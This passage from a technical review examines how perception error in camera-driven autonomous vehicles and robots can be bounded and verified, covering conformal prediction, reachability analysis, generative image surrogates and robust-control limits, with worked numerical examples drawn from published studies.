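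If the safety check uses the planner's lane detection, the planner and the check can fail together in a new way. Suppose the planner misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane line. The original check would stop the car, but the new one may wrongly assign the obstacle to the next lane and only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if only the obstacle detector fails. They show that the check must not use any output that also feeds the obstacle detector, since one fault could then disable both. Lane detection is acceptable under their definition because neither detector uses the other's output.

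Under that definition, the two can still share a cause of failure. In TransFuser++, both outputs come from one learned model with the same camera and lidar inputs. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the risk rises when both fail, but call the rise marginal. Under their formula, it can be large. In an example with invented values, a lane fault alone causes a system failure with probability 0.1, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and a lane fault misleads the check half the time. When both detectors fail, the probability of a system failure is then 0.91 without a check, 0.10 with the original check and about 0.51 with the new one. The extra risk is small overall only if the detectors rarely fail together, and Bansal and colleagues tested neither lane faults nor sensor faults.

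In certified control, the monitor shares the network's sensors but not its interpretation of their data. An error in the network can't create false lidar points, but a faulty lidar unit can still mislead the monitor, so Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor. RSS relies on at least two independent sensing subsystems for every object. Both approaches are harder to apply in a car with only cameras. A single lidar point is physical evidence of a clear line of sight, but a single pixel doesn't show distance. A camera-based monitor therefore has to interpret the image, which is the task that made the learned system hard to verify.

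## Can perception error be bounded where it matters?

Robust controllers, tightened barrier functions and most safety checks depend on a bound on perception error. Engineers who favour modular designs therefore have to find a bound that holds in use, including in bad weather.

Dean and colleagues bounded the error by assuming that it grows no faster than a certain rate with distance from the training images. Others use the network's weights to calculate how much its output can change, train a second model to predict the error, or count errors on held-out data.

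### Calculating the limit from the weights

*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) assumes a limit on how far noise or tampering can change the image, which gives each pixel a range of possible values. A neural network is a chain of sums and simple functions with known weights, so a computer can use these ranges to calculate a range for the output, layer by layer.

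Simple ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose a pixel p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron outputs p, another outputs p − 0.2, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. The neurons' ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4, so the calculated range for the result is 0 to 0.4. The true result is always 0.2, because both neurons depend on the same pixel and its changes cancel. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

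Wang and colleagues therefore use the simple ranges only as a first step. They then describe the links between neurons with linear inequalities, which account for shared inputs, and use an optimiser to find the largest and smallest values of the most important neurons. To save time, they include only a few preceding layers in each calculation.

One test of this approach used a small network that reads handwritten digits and outputs a number near 0 for even digits and near 1 for odd ones. On average over 100 images, the calculated limits let the output move by about 0.1 in either direction, and the widest limits were −0.25 and +0.29. Limits are harder to calculate for larger inputs, and a colour image of 800 × 600 pixels contains 1.44 million numbers, compared with 784 for each digit. Calculating limits that hold around every possible image, not just the current one, is harder still. That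 problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for all large networks.

Even a perfect calculation of how far the output can move when pixels change would leave out the network's error on the clean image. If a network is off by 0.3 metres on a clean image and noise can move its output by another 0.1, the total error can reach 0.4. Wang and colleagues assume that the error on clean images is zero. They write that their method extends easily to networks with a known limit on that error, but that finding such a limit is generally very challenging. Engineers need that limit for most cameras. The method is also poorly suited to snow on the lane lines, because a limit on pixel changes that is loose enough to allow for snow also allows for pictures of a different road.

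### Learning the size of the error

A network's mistakes often follow a pattern, and a second model can learn it. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, treat the camera and network as a black box. They put the system in known states, record the states that the network reports, and write

true state − reported state = bias + noise

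Both the bias and the spread of the noise vary with the reported state. They are estimated with *Gaussian processes*, a regression method that returns a bell curve for each input instead of a single number.

Suppose that when the network reports an offset of 0.3 metres, the true offset is on average 0.1 metres larger, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The true offset then lies within two standard deviations of its mean, between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, about 95% of the time. At a reported offset of 1.2 metres, the bias might be 0.4 metres and the standard deviation 0.2, which gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 metres. A single limit for the whole lane would have to allow for an error of 0.8 metres even near the centre, where the network is much more accurate.

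The method trains a controller together with a barrier function that allows for these ranges. If the ranges are too wide for training to succeed, the algorithm collects more samples where they cause trouble. More samples can't help when the network gives the same output for two very different states, so the algorithm lists the outputs it could not handle, and engineers can use the list to see where to improve the network. In the reported experiments, the resulting controllers coped with perception errors on two simple systems and in lane keeping with a deep network in the CARLA simulator.

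Perception errors don't always follow a bell curve, though. For example, a detector that sometimes picks the next lane's line has many errors near zero and a few near 1.75 metres. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) does not assume a bell curve. It trains a neural network, called an *inverse perception contract*, that takes a reported value and the machine's own state and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value, and also large ellipsoids, because a large enough one would always contain it.

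On test data, the true value fell outside the ellipsoid less than 0.2% of the time. A quadcopter then had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high. It landed safely with the contract, and a baseline controller without it failed. However, the perception module was conventional software that looks for a printed marker, and most of its error arose because the camera was not synchronised with the system that tracked the quadcopter. The experiment supports the idea of learned error sets but provides little evidence about deep perception.

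The paper also proves a limit on the true miss rate:

miss rate ≤ average training loss + c·√(p/N) + ε

Here p is the number of weights, N is the number of samples, and c depends on the network and the training settings. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2Nε²). If c is 12, bringing the middle term down to 1% takes 1.44 million samples for every weight in the network. For realistic amounts of data, the 0.2% measured on the test set is therefore much better evidence than the theorem. Both the test result and the theorem assume that future samples come from the same conditions as the training data. The researchers changed the settings of the perception software and found that the ellipsoids fitted the settings used in training. They saw this as a sign that the ellipsoids were not needlessly large, but such a close fit also leaves little room for new conditions.

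### Counting errors with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* needs no model of the error. Engineers run the network on n held-out images with known true values, in the conditions in which they plan to use it. They choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the n errors from smallest to largest, and take the error at position

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

With 999 held-out errors and a miss rate of 5%, k is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the bound is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 0.42 metres, the next error will be at most 0.42 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

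The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. Adding the next error to the list brings it to 1,000 entries. If all of them arose in the same way, the new one is equally likely to take any place, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. Statisticians call such errors *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The argument works for any network, although a bad one gets a large bound. The bound is finite only if k is no larger than n, which for a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 errors.

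The 95% is an average over all the calibration samples engineers might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can give a bound that covers only 94% of future errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule to guard against this. To be 95% confident that a particular sample of 999 gives at least 95% coverage, it takes the 988th smallest error instead of the 950th.

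The 95% is also an average over conditions, which is a more serious problem for a car. If 5% of images show snow, a bound that fails on every snowy image and holds on all the others still holds on 95% of images.

### From one image to a whole drive

A controller needs the bound to hold throughout a manoeuvre. Suppose a manoeuvre has 100 steps and the bound should hold at all of them with 95% probability. By the *union bound*, the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the chances at the individual steps. To keep that sum at 5%, the miss rate per step can be only 0.05%. Then k = 0.9995 × (n + 1), which is no larger than n only if n is at least 1,999. With exactly 1,999 errors, the bound is the largest error in the sample.

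Those samples have to be independent, so 1,999 consecutive images from one drive do not qualify. A one-minute drive with Tesla's system has 2,160 steps and would need at least 43,199 independent samples.

Calibrating on whole trajectories avoids this problem. Each recorded drive counts as one sample, and its score is the largest error at any step. With 999 drives, the 950th smallest score bounds every error in the next drive, again with 95% probability. The errors within a drive can depend on each other in any way, and 19 drives are enough for a finite bound.

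The drawback is that the hardest step sets the bound for all the others. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tighten the bound at easier steps by dividing each error by a typical error for that step before taking the maximum over all steps. If typical errors are 0.1 metres at an easy step and 0.5 metres at a hard one, and the bound on the divided errors is 3, the controller allows for 0.3 metres of error at the easy step and 1.5 metres at the hard one.

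### How a new controller can break the bound

The argument about ranks fails if the next error arises differently from the others, for instance because it has started to rain. It can also fail when engineers calibrate the bound while one controller drives and then build it into a new controller, which can take the machine into situations with different errors.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the error is in a model of motion instead of a camera. A machine's position x must stay above zero. In the engineers' model, a command u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so commands push x the wrong way. During calibration the command is always −0.3, which moves x up, away from danger, so every run is safe. With a 10% miss rate, the bound on the model's error is 1.34.

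The engineers then give this bound, calculated from entirely safe runs, to a barrier-function controller as its safety margin. The margin leads the controller to issue commands of 1.34 − 0.5x, which should keep x away from zero according to the model but actually push x down. At x = 0 the model's error is 2.68, twice the bound, and the probability that a run stays safe is zero.

Few real models get the direction of a command wrong, but Dean and colleagues pointed out that the same kind of shift can affect cameras.

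### Adding a margin for the shift

*Robust conformal prediction* adds a margin M to the bound, where M is the most that a change in conditions can add to the error. The guarantee still holds after the change, provided that M is known.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, calculate M for changes that the controller itself causes. A car keeps a certain distance from the predicted path of a pedestrian, who reacts to the car. If the car starts to pass closer, the pedestrian may behave differently and make the old prediction errors a poor guide. The researchers therefore change the distance in stages and recalibrate at each one. Let r be the present allowance for prediction error, q the bound measured while the car uses it, and r′ the next allowance. They require

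r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

where κ limits how much the prediction error can grow for each metre of change in the allowance. With r = 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.3, the smallest r′ is 1.23 metres. The extra 0.23 metres covers what the pedestrian might do differently when the car passes 0.77 metres closer.

Like the product S·G in the theorem of Dean and colleagues, the constant κ measures how strongly a change feeds back on itself. The formula for r′ requires κ below 1, and the proof that the allowance converges requires κ below 1/3. To calculate κ, the researchers assume limits on how sharply the pedestrian and the car's planner react. In the 2026 work, the corresponding calculated limit grows exponentially with run length, so the researchers suggest estimating it from data for long runs. The 2025 method also needs an initial allowance that is already safe.

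Both papers compared the method with simpler rules in simulation, with a target of 90% coverage. In the 2025 test, a pedestrian moved away from the car, and the predictor was designed to ignore this. In the 2026 test, a robot with an imperfect model of its own motion crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles.

| Test | Recalibrated with a margin | Recalibrated without a margin | Calibrated once |
|---|---|---|---|
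| Car and pedestrian | At the target | Near zero at first, then recovers | Near zero |
| Maze | 99.8% | 87.2% | 66.8% |

These differences in coverage are large, but all three methods avoided every collision in the maze. A bound can fail without causing a crash if the controller has room to spare, so the maze results don't show that the new method prevents more collisions. In a third test, with simulated quadcopters, the allowance shrank from 8 metres to about 1, again with no collisions under any method. The allowance settled in that test, although the proof that it settles did not apply because the test used κ = 0.6.

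Rahaman and colleagues address external changes, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility, and assume that the system can observe a quantity describing the change. A generative model, trained on data from several environments, produces artificial prediction errors to match the observed value. Conformal prediction uses these in place of recorded errors, and a margin covers the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.

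The simulation placed a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents and used the agents' average sideways speed as the observed quantity. The generative model was trained on five environments and tested on those and five others. With the margin, coverage reached the 90% target in all ten, and there were almost no collisions. When the vehicle planned its whole path in advance, both a fixed calibration and artificial errors without the margin led to collisions. When it replanned at every step, collisions were rarer even where coverage was poor.

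Four of the five new environments lay between environments in the training set, so the tests provide little evidence about conditions outside that range. Rahaman and colleagues also state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from test data, and for a new environment they use data from the most similar ones. Generating the artificial errors also slows each planning step from 42 milliseconds to up to half a second.

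These tests of shifting conditions measured errors in predicting how other agents or the machine itself would move, not camera error. Other researchers have used conformal prediction with uncertain sensors, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that work requires exchangeable data. To apply the margin for a new controller to a camera, engineers would have to know how fast perception error can change as the car takes a different path, which is similar to the slope Dean and colleagues had to assume. The generative approach would need a reliable measure of something like fog density, possibly from the same camera the fog affects.

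### The price of tuning to clear weather

Engineers also use measured errors to tune the estimator that combines camera readings with a model of motion. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that the setting with the lowest average error in the measured conditions is needlessly sensitive to changes in the noise.

Their estimator predicts the state, compares the prediction with the camera's reading, and corrects the prediction by a gain K times the difference. The simplest case shows the idea. Suppose that the prediction is always zero, the true value varies around it with variance Q, and the camera adds noise with variance R. The estimate is K times the reading, and its average squared error is

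P = (1 − K)²·Q + K²·R

The first term is the error from giving the camera too little weight, and the second is the error from its noise. P is smallest at K = Q/(Q + R), which gives the Kalman filter for this case. If R increases by one unit, P increases by K², so K² is the estimator's sensitivity to noise. Lowering K from the Kalman value reduces this sensitivity but increases the error in the original conditions.

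In the table, Q is 1, and R is 0.25 in clear weather and 2.25 in rain, all invented values.

| Gain K | Squared error in clear weather | Squared error in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, best for clear weather | 0.20 | 1.48 |
| 0.50, a compromise | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.31, best for rain | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The general proof covers systems with many state variables, where K is a matrix. Al Makdah and colleagues look for the gain with the lowest sensitivity among those whose error P stays below a chosen limit, and show that each limit has exactly one solution. Any small change to that gain that reduces the sensitivity must increase the error, since otherwise a better gain would exist. A looser limit therefore always allows a lower sensitivity, and the Kalman filter, at the tightest possible limit, has the highest sensitivity of these solutions.

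A simulated vehicle then used a camera to follow a path. The Kalman filter did better with the expected noise, and a more cautious filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times as large. Perception errors recorded in CARLA in clear and rainy weather did not follow a bell curve, but six estimators tested on them showed the same pattern.

The title overstates the result. The theorem is about the gain of a linear estimator, so it doesn't imply that a more accurate network must be less robust. A network that reads lane lines better in both sun and rain lowers both values of R and improves every row of the table. The trade-off also assumes that K stays fixed. A car that recognises rain can switch K from 0.80 to 0.31, much as the method of Rahaman and colleagues adjusts its bound. If K has to stay fixed, the designer must decide in advance how much noisier the camera might become, which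 again requires knowing the size of the shift.

### Measuring coverage in rare weather

Engineers could settle much of this dispute by measurement. They would fix the bound, install the controller that uses it, and then record new drives in fog, snow and low sun, with an independent system measuring the car's true position. For each condition, they would report the share of drives in which the error stayed within the bound throughout. They would report the conditions separately because a pooled figure could hide a complete failure in snow, as the example with 5% snowy images shows.

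Modest claims require a manageable number of drives. If the bound holds on every one of 59 independent drives in fog, engineers can be 95% confident that it holds on at least 95% of such drives. To claim with the same confidence that it holds on at least 99.9%, they would need 2,995 drives without a miss for each kind of weather.

They would also have to report the size of the bound. A car with 0.8 metres of room on each side gains little from a bound of 2 metres, even if the error never exceeds it. If the bounds hold in fog and snow and are small enough for the controller to find a safe command, the modular argument works where its critics most doubt it. Otherwise, the guarantee applies only in the weather engineers calibrated it in, and the car must recognise when it has left those conditions.

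## Can a camera-driven controller be verified before use?

A bound on perception error limits how wrong the controller's input can be. Engineers also want to show in advance that the car can't reach a dangerous state, even from starting states they never test. *Reachability analysis* does this by calculating a set that contains every state the car could reach. If no state in that set is dangerous, the car is safe.

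### One cell and one step

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, tested such calculations on a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write out the same benchmark in full. The state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. Every 0.05 seconds the controller chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1, and the state changes to

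next d = d − 0.05·v

next v = v − 0.05·(2.53 + 5.40·u)

The car may start anywhere from 0 to 60 metres away, at any speed up to 30 metres per second. The method can't check infinitely many starting states one by one, so it divides them into a 100 × 100 grid and checks each cell as a whole.

One cell covers distances from 21.0 to 21.6 metres and speeds from 10.2 to 10.5 metres per second. If every image the camera could take from this cell leads to a braking command between 0.4 and 0.6, then after one step the distance must lie between 20.47 and 21.09 metres and the speed between 9.91 and 10.27 metres per second. The computer then starts from this new box, finds the range of commands for it, and repeats. The cell is *verified* if the highest possible speed falls to zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive.

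In that step, the range of speeds grew from 0.30 to about 0.35 metres per second. At the same rate, it would be about 2.5 metres per second wide after 40 steps. Some of that width would be false, because the box includes a car that is at 21.0 metres but brakes as gently as one at 21.6. Ranges calculated layer by layer through a network have the same problem. If a box like this touches the obstacle, the car might crash or the calculation might be too loose, so the cell stays *unresolved*. If a simulated car starting in the cell crashes, the cell is *falsified*.

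Cai and colleagues reduce the false width in two ways. They include the equations of motion in the analysed network, so that the analysis keeps track of which command goes with which state. They also join several steps into one large network, which avoids rounding the result up to whole grid cells after every step. On a second benchmark, an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs.

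### Why the camera is the obstacle

The example assumed a known range of commands for every possible image. Computing that range requires a mathematical description of a set of images, such as "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", an example from Cai and colleagues. But nobody has a formula that converts a car's position into pixels. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established method for modelling the range of images that a system might encounter in the real world.

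The method divides the states into cells, but it cannot feasibly do the same with the images because there would be too many cells. The taxiing benchmark's images are only 8 × 16 pixels, yet splitting each pixel's brightness into just two ranges would produce 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

### Leaving the images out

One way around the problem is to model the perception module's outputs instead of the camera's images. In a later paper on the lane-keeping car, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) replace the camera and LaneNet with an *abstraction*, a simple rule that gives a set of possible outputs for each true state.

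The researchers divide the states into regions and fit a straight-line formula to LaneNet's average output in each. An optimiser then finds how far an output can differ from that average before the car's next move would break the safety requirement. The abstraction allows outputs up to almost that distance from the average, so a car that uses it in place of its camera is safe by construction. The researchers also confirmed this with a program that checks the controller's actual code.

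Suppose the car is 1.0 metre off centre, LaneNet's estimates average 0.9 metres, and the car stays safe as long as the estimate is within 0.3 metres of that average. The set then runs from 0.6 to 1.2 metres. The remaining step is to measure how often LaneNet's estimates fall inside it. If the estimates for 280 of 300 test images do, the share is 93%, and the researchers' formula gives 90% confidence that the true share is at least 87%.

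In the best regions, more than 90% of LaneNet's reports fell inside the set, but almost none did in the middle of the lane. The safety requirement was that the car's tracking error must never grow. When the car is perfectly centred, any wrong report makes the error grow, so the set shrinks to almost nothing. When the researchers required only that the error stay below a ceiling, the gap in the middle disappeared. Gaps remained where a large offset combined with a large heading error, states that are actually dangerous.

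Calculating the sets of safe reports took less than ten seconds per region on average because it uses no images. If engineers retrain or replace LaneNet, the same sets still apply, and the team only has to measure the new network against them. However, having 90% of reports fall inside the sets does not prove that the real system is safe, because a proof would require every report to fall inside.

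Hsieh and colleagues tried this only on systems that report a position and a heading. An end-to-end controller reports neither, but engineers could apply the same idea to its commands by calculating which steering angles are safe in each state and measuring how often the network outputs one of them.

### A generator in place of the camera

The other approach keeps the images but takes them from a source that a computer can analyse. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to generate images that a camera might capture in each state. This *perception surrogate* replaces the camera during verification.

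The researchers' benchmark is a Cessna that taxis at 5 metres per second while a neural network estimates its position from images taken by a camera on the wing. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They then trained an image generator together with a second network that learned to distinguish the generator's images from the simulator's. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers called *latents*. The latents account for differences between images with the same sideways position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

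Joining the generator to the controller gives one network that takes four numbers and returns a steering angle. A computer can analyse this network as it would a controller with ordinary sensors. Katz and colleagues proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre line within a few seconds.

The last condition limits the method. For each training image, the researchers searched for the closest image the generator could produce for the same state, to see how much the generator leaves out. This can reveal missing variety, but only variety that appears in the images they collected. It doesn't cover skid marks or shadows on parts of the runway those images don't show.

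### Ten thousand cells of braking

The braking benchmark is harder. Its 32 × 32-pixel images, in grey or colour, show a street instead of a runway. The table gives the results for all 10,000 cells. A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor, and Akinwande and colleagues used a fast data-centre GPU.

| Images | Verification by | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
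| Grey | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Akinwande and colleagues begin with the step that takes the least computation, simulating thousands of runs from each cell and marking the cell as falsified if any run ends in a crash. For the remaining cells, they calculate forwards as in the example and split a cell into smaller pieces when its range is too wide. If that fails, they also calculate backwards from the collision to find the states that could lead to it. If the forward set at some step contains none of these states, the cell is safe. This backward step verified 3,774 of the grey cells. Joining many steps into one network, as Cai and colleagues had done, settled only three more, and the researchers don't yet know why.

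Nearly all the computing time went on cells that the earlier method had not verified. The 2,669 cells it had verified took less than 10 GPU-hours. In the colour benchmark, the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, so the method hasn't failed on them. The researchers estimate that finishing this benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

The perception network in the original benchmark relies on *attention*, a mechanism that weighs different parts of an image against each other. The colour result uses a simpler network. To test how much this difference matters, the researchers allotted about 10 GPU-hours to each of three networks, starting from the same block of difficult cells.

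| Network that estimates distance | Weights | Average error | Cells verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Original attention network | 1,730,000 | 0.166 m | 10 |

The most accurate network took almost an hour per cell to verify, compared with about five minutes for the convolutional one. Engineers who require a proof may therefore have to choose a less accurate network. All three networks and their input images are far smaller than those used in road cars.

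### Most of the crashes were unavoidable

More than a third of the cells ended in a crash, mostly because the car started too close to the obstacle to stop, rather than because the perception network failed. With the brakes fully on, the car slows at 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 m/s², so it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second, that is 56.7 metres. The benchmark includes starting states at that speed only a few metres from the obstacle, and it counts a distance of zero or less as a collision.

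Adding up the stopping distances over all speeds from 0 to 30 gives the part of the grid where no controller could stop in time:

30³ / (3 × 15.86) = 567, out of 60 × 30 = 1,800

The region where the car cannot stop in time covers 31.5% of the grid's area. The method marks a whole cell as falsified if it finds a crash from any part of it, and this region touches at least about 3,250 cells. A misread image or a controller that brakes too late can therefore account for at most about 210 of the 3,464 falsified grey cells. The car stops from nearly every state in which stopping is possible.

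The significance of this result depends on the quality of the images. The grey generator has four latents, each limited to values between −0.01 and 0.01, and none has a physical meaning. When Akinwande and colleagues compared its images with new frames from the simulator, the images matched the average brightness but lost the structure of the scene. The only complete result on this benchmark therefore applies to a car controlled from rather poor images of a street.

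The colour version uses a better generator, whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. This makes the proof easy to interpret, because a verified cell is safe at every sun height. The proof is also conservative, since it allows the sun's height to jump between frames. But it doesn't cover fog, rain or a different obstacle, and in both versions the controller receives the car's true speed.

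Both benchmarks also use modular controllers. The aircraft's network estimates position and heading, and a simple formula turns these into a steering angle. The car's network estimates distance, and a second network chooses the braking. These results therefore do not show whether the method would work as well on a controller without such intermediate estimates.

### From pixels to actions

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) verify controllers that turn a 96 × 96 pixel greyscale image directly into an action. Their surrogate has no latent variables and generates exactly one image for each state. They tested it on a braking car and three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, over 20 steps each.

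| Task | State variables | Time limit | Share left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2 | 400 s | 1.0% |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 2 | 400 s | 4.3% |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 800 s | 8.2% |
| Braking | 4 | 800 s | 55.6% |

The braking result is not comparable with the complete result of Akinwande and colleagues, though it looks much worse. Geng and colleagues allowed 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with a thousand hours on a graphics processor for Akinwande and colleagues. Their car's brake strength and base deceleration could also vary, which doubled the number of state variables. Other differences made their problem easier. Their runs lasted only two seconds, compared with nearly twelve, and a surrogate with one image per state leaves out changes of light.

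On average, the surrogate and the controller together caused 67% to 78% of the false width, and the equations of motion caused the rest. In the largest cells, the share from the surrogate and the controller rose to between 83% and 96%. Using more computing power on the car's dynamics would therefore do little to reduce the false width.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) presents a method that needs no learned generator. It splits a simple scene into its moving parts, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and calculates how each part's pixels change as the part turns or shifts. This gives limits that hold for every image of the scene. Someone has to list the parts and their movements first, which is feasible for a pendulum but not for a busy street.

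Steering on a road is the subject of Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained small end-to-end networks to steer a simulated car at 20 miles per hour on a highway and on a city road. At fixed points along each route they took one picture in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

image(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

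As the degradation strength s goes from 0 to 1, the picture changes gradually from clear to fully degraded. A computer can calculate how far the steering may move over this whole range, including at strengths that nobody has driven in.

To decide how much movement is acceptable, the researchers used the sideways drift that a lasting steering error δ causes in a car with wheelbase L:

drift = v²·T²·δ / (2L)

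A vehicle with a wheelbase of 3.005 metres is travelling at 8.94 metres per second with 0.67 metres of room on each side. A steering error of 0.84 degrees would use up that room in 1.85 seconds. The network passes if its average steering shift over the whole route stays below 0.84 degrees.

In 10 of the 12 meaningful cases, the verdict matched what happened when the car drove. In the other two, the method erred on the safe side by rejecting a network that kept its lane. However, the researchers had chosen T to fit the highway results, so the agreement on the highway is partly a result of that choice.

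Passing this test doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane. A network that steers 1.5 degrees too far left for half the route and 1.5 degrees too far right for the other half has an average shift of zero. The calculation also covers only the points where the researchers took the pictures, so it can't reveal whether one steering error leads to larger ones.

Ghalan and colleagues describe a network trained only in clear weather that drove off the city road on every lap in fog. Its calculated shift was 0.69 of the limit in full fog but reached 1.01 at 41% fog strength, so they conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. But the failed laps took place in full fog, where the calculated shift was within the limit. A problem at 41% strength can't explain them, so the method may have rejected a bad network for the wrong reason.

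Formal verification of end-to-end driving under realistic disturbances has been described as largely unexplored. The braking study by Geng and colleagues comes closest to a formal certificate, but it covers only two seconds of driving towards a stopped vehicle and uses a surrogate for the camera.

### A proof about generated images

None of the proofs that use a learned generator applies to a real camera, as Akinwande and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both say. For a proof to apply, every real image taken in a given state would have to lead to a command within the range calculated for that state.

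Simulated images used for verification must draw the same response from the controller as the images they replace, as well as look similar. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. In the hill-climbing task, Geng and colleagues trained one surrogate to match the images alone and another to match the controller's actions as well. The second surrogate's images were slightly less accurate, but its average error in the controller's commands was 0.018, compared with 0.248 for the first.

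Engineers could therefore compare commands instead of pixels by driving a real car, recording its true state with an independent system, and checking whether each command fell within the range calculated for that state. This would support a statistical claim with the same limits as the error bounds from held-out data. A crash found with the surrogate is easier to use than a proof, because engineers can recreate the situation on a test track and see whether the real car crashes too.

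### A fair test of merged designs

Nobody has yet shown that end-to-end designs are harder to verify with a surrogate than modular ones. The verifier analyses everything from state to command as one function, whether or not that function includes an explicit estimate, such as distance. An explicit estimate might help, because the verifier can bound that one number and then analyse the controller as a smaller problem. But splitting the problem there can also discard the link between state and command, which makes the computed range of commands wider than the true range.

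A direct comparison would use the same task, surrogate, verification method and computing time for every controller. Researchers would train a modular controller, a jointly trained one and an end-to-end one, matched in size and in how well they drive, and count the cells left unresolved for each. They would exclude starting states from which no controller could stop, and repeat the test with larger networks and images. If the end-to-end controller left many more cells unresolved, the result would directly support the claim that modular designs are easier to verify. If the counts were similar, the advantage of modular designs would depend on methods like that of Hsieh and colleagues, which check the controller once and let engineers replace the perception network without repeating the proof.

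## Which design performs better?

A controller that is harder to verify may still be worth using if it drives or flies much better than the alternatives. To find out, engineers have to compare designs on the same task and know the best performance any controller could achieve on it. Otherwise they may blame one design for failures that every design would share.

### A limit set by what the camera sees

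A stick is easier to balance on a fingertip if you watch its tip rather than a point near your finger. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect in simulation. A pole stands on a cart that slides towards and away from a camera, and a controller pushes the cart to keep the pole upright. The researchers hid the upper part of the pole, trained a network to estimate the distance to the highest visible point, and gave the controller only that estimate.

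Left alone, the pole falls, and at first its lean grows by a constant factor p at each time step. For a pole 1 metre long on a heavy cart, with steps of 0.02 seconds,

p = 1 + 0.02 × √(9.81 / 1) = 1.063

The pole can also tip around the visible point while the cart slides the other way. The visible point then stays where it is, so the estimate doesn't change even though the pole is falling. This hidden lean grows by a factor q at each step, which depends on the length of pole above the visible point. If that point is 0.9 metres up, 0.1 metres are hidden, and

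q = 1 + 0.02 × √(9.81 / 0.1) = 1.198

Whatever the controller does, the loop must amplify some sensor errors by at least

|(pq − 1) / (p − q)| = 0.273 / 0.135 = 2.0

Errors that rise and fall at the worst frequency therefore make the visible point swing at least twice as far as the errors. Hiding more of the pole brings q closer to p, and this minimum gain rises to 3.6 when the visible point is at 0.7 metres. The limit also applies to nonlinear controllers, as long as the pole stays nearly upright. It also restricts Dean and colleagues' modular guarantee, which requires S·G to be below 1. If the gain G can't be less than 3.6, the perception error may grow by at most 0.28 metres per metre.

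Xu and colleagues trained a separate perception network for each height and each of two cameras, using 40,000 images per network. The typical error was about 0.5 millimetres with a depth camera (0.03% of the range of distances) and 4 millimetres with a colour camera (0.25%). They then tried two kinds of controller. One learned by reinforcement learning and received the last 200 estimates. The other was a robust controller, designed for the worst case from a linear model fitted to recorded motion. A run succeeded if the pole stayed up for ten seconds.

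| Highest visible point | Least possible amplification | Depth camera: reinforcement learning / robust control | Colour camera: reinforcement learning / robust control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m (whole pole) | 1 | 100% / 66% | 58% / 35% |
| 0.9 m | 2.0 | 99% / 41% | 1% / 31% |
| 0.8 m | 2.7 | 69% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
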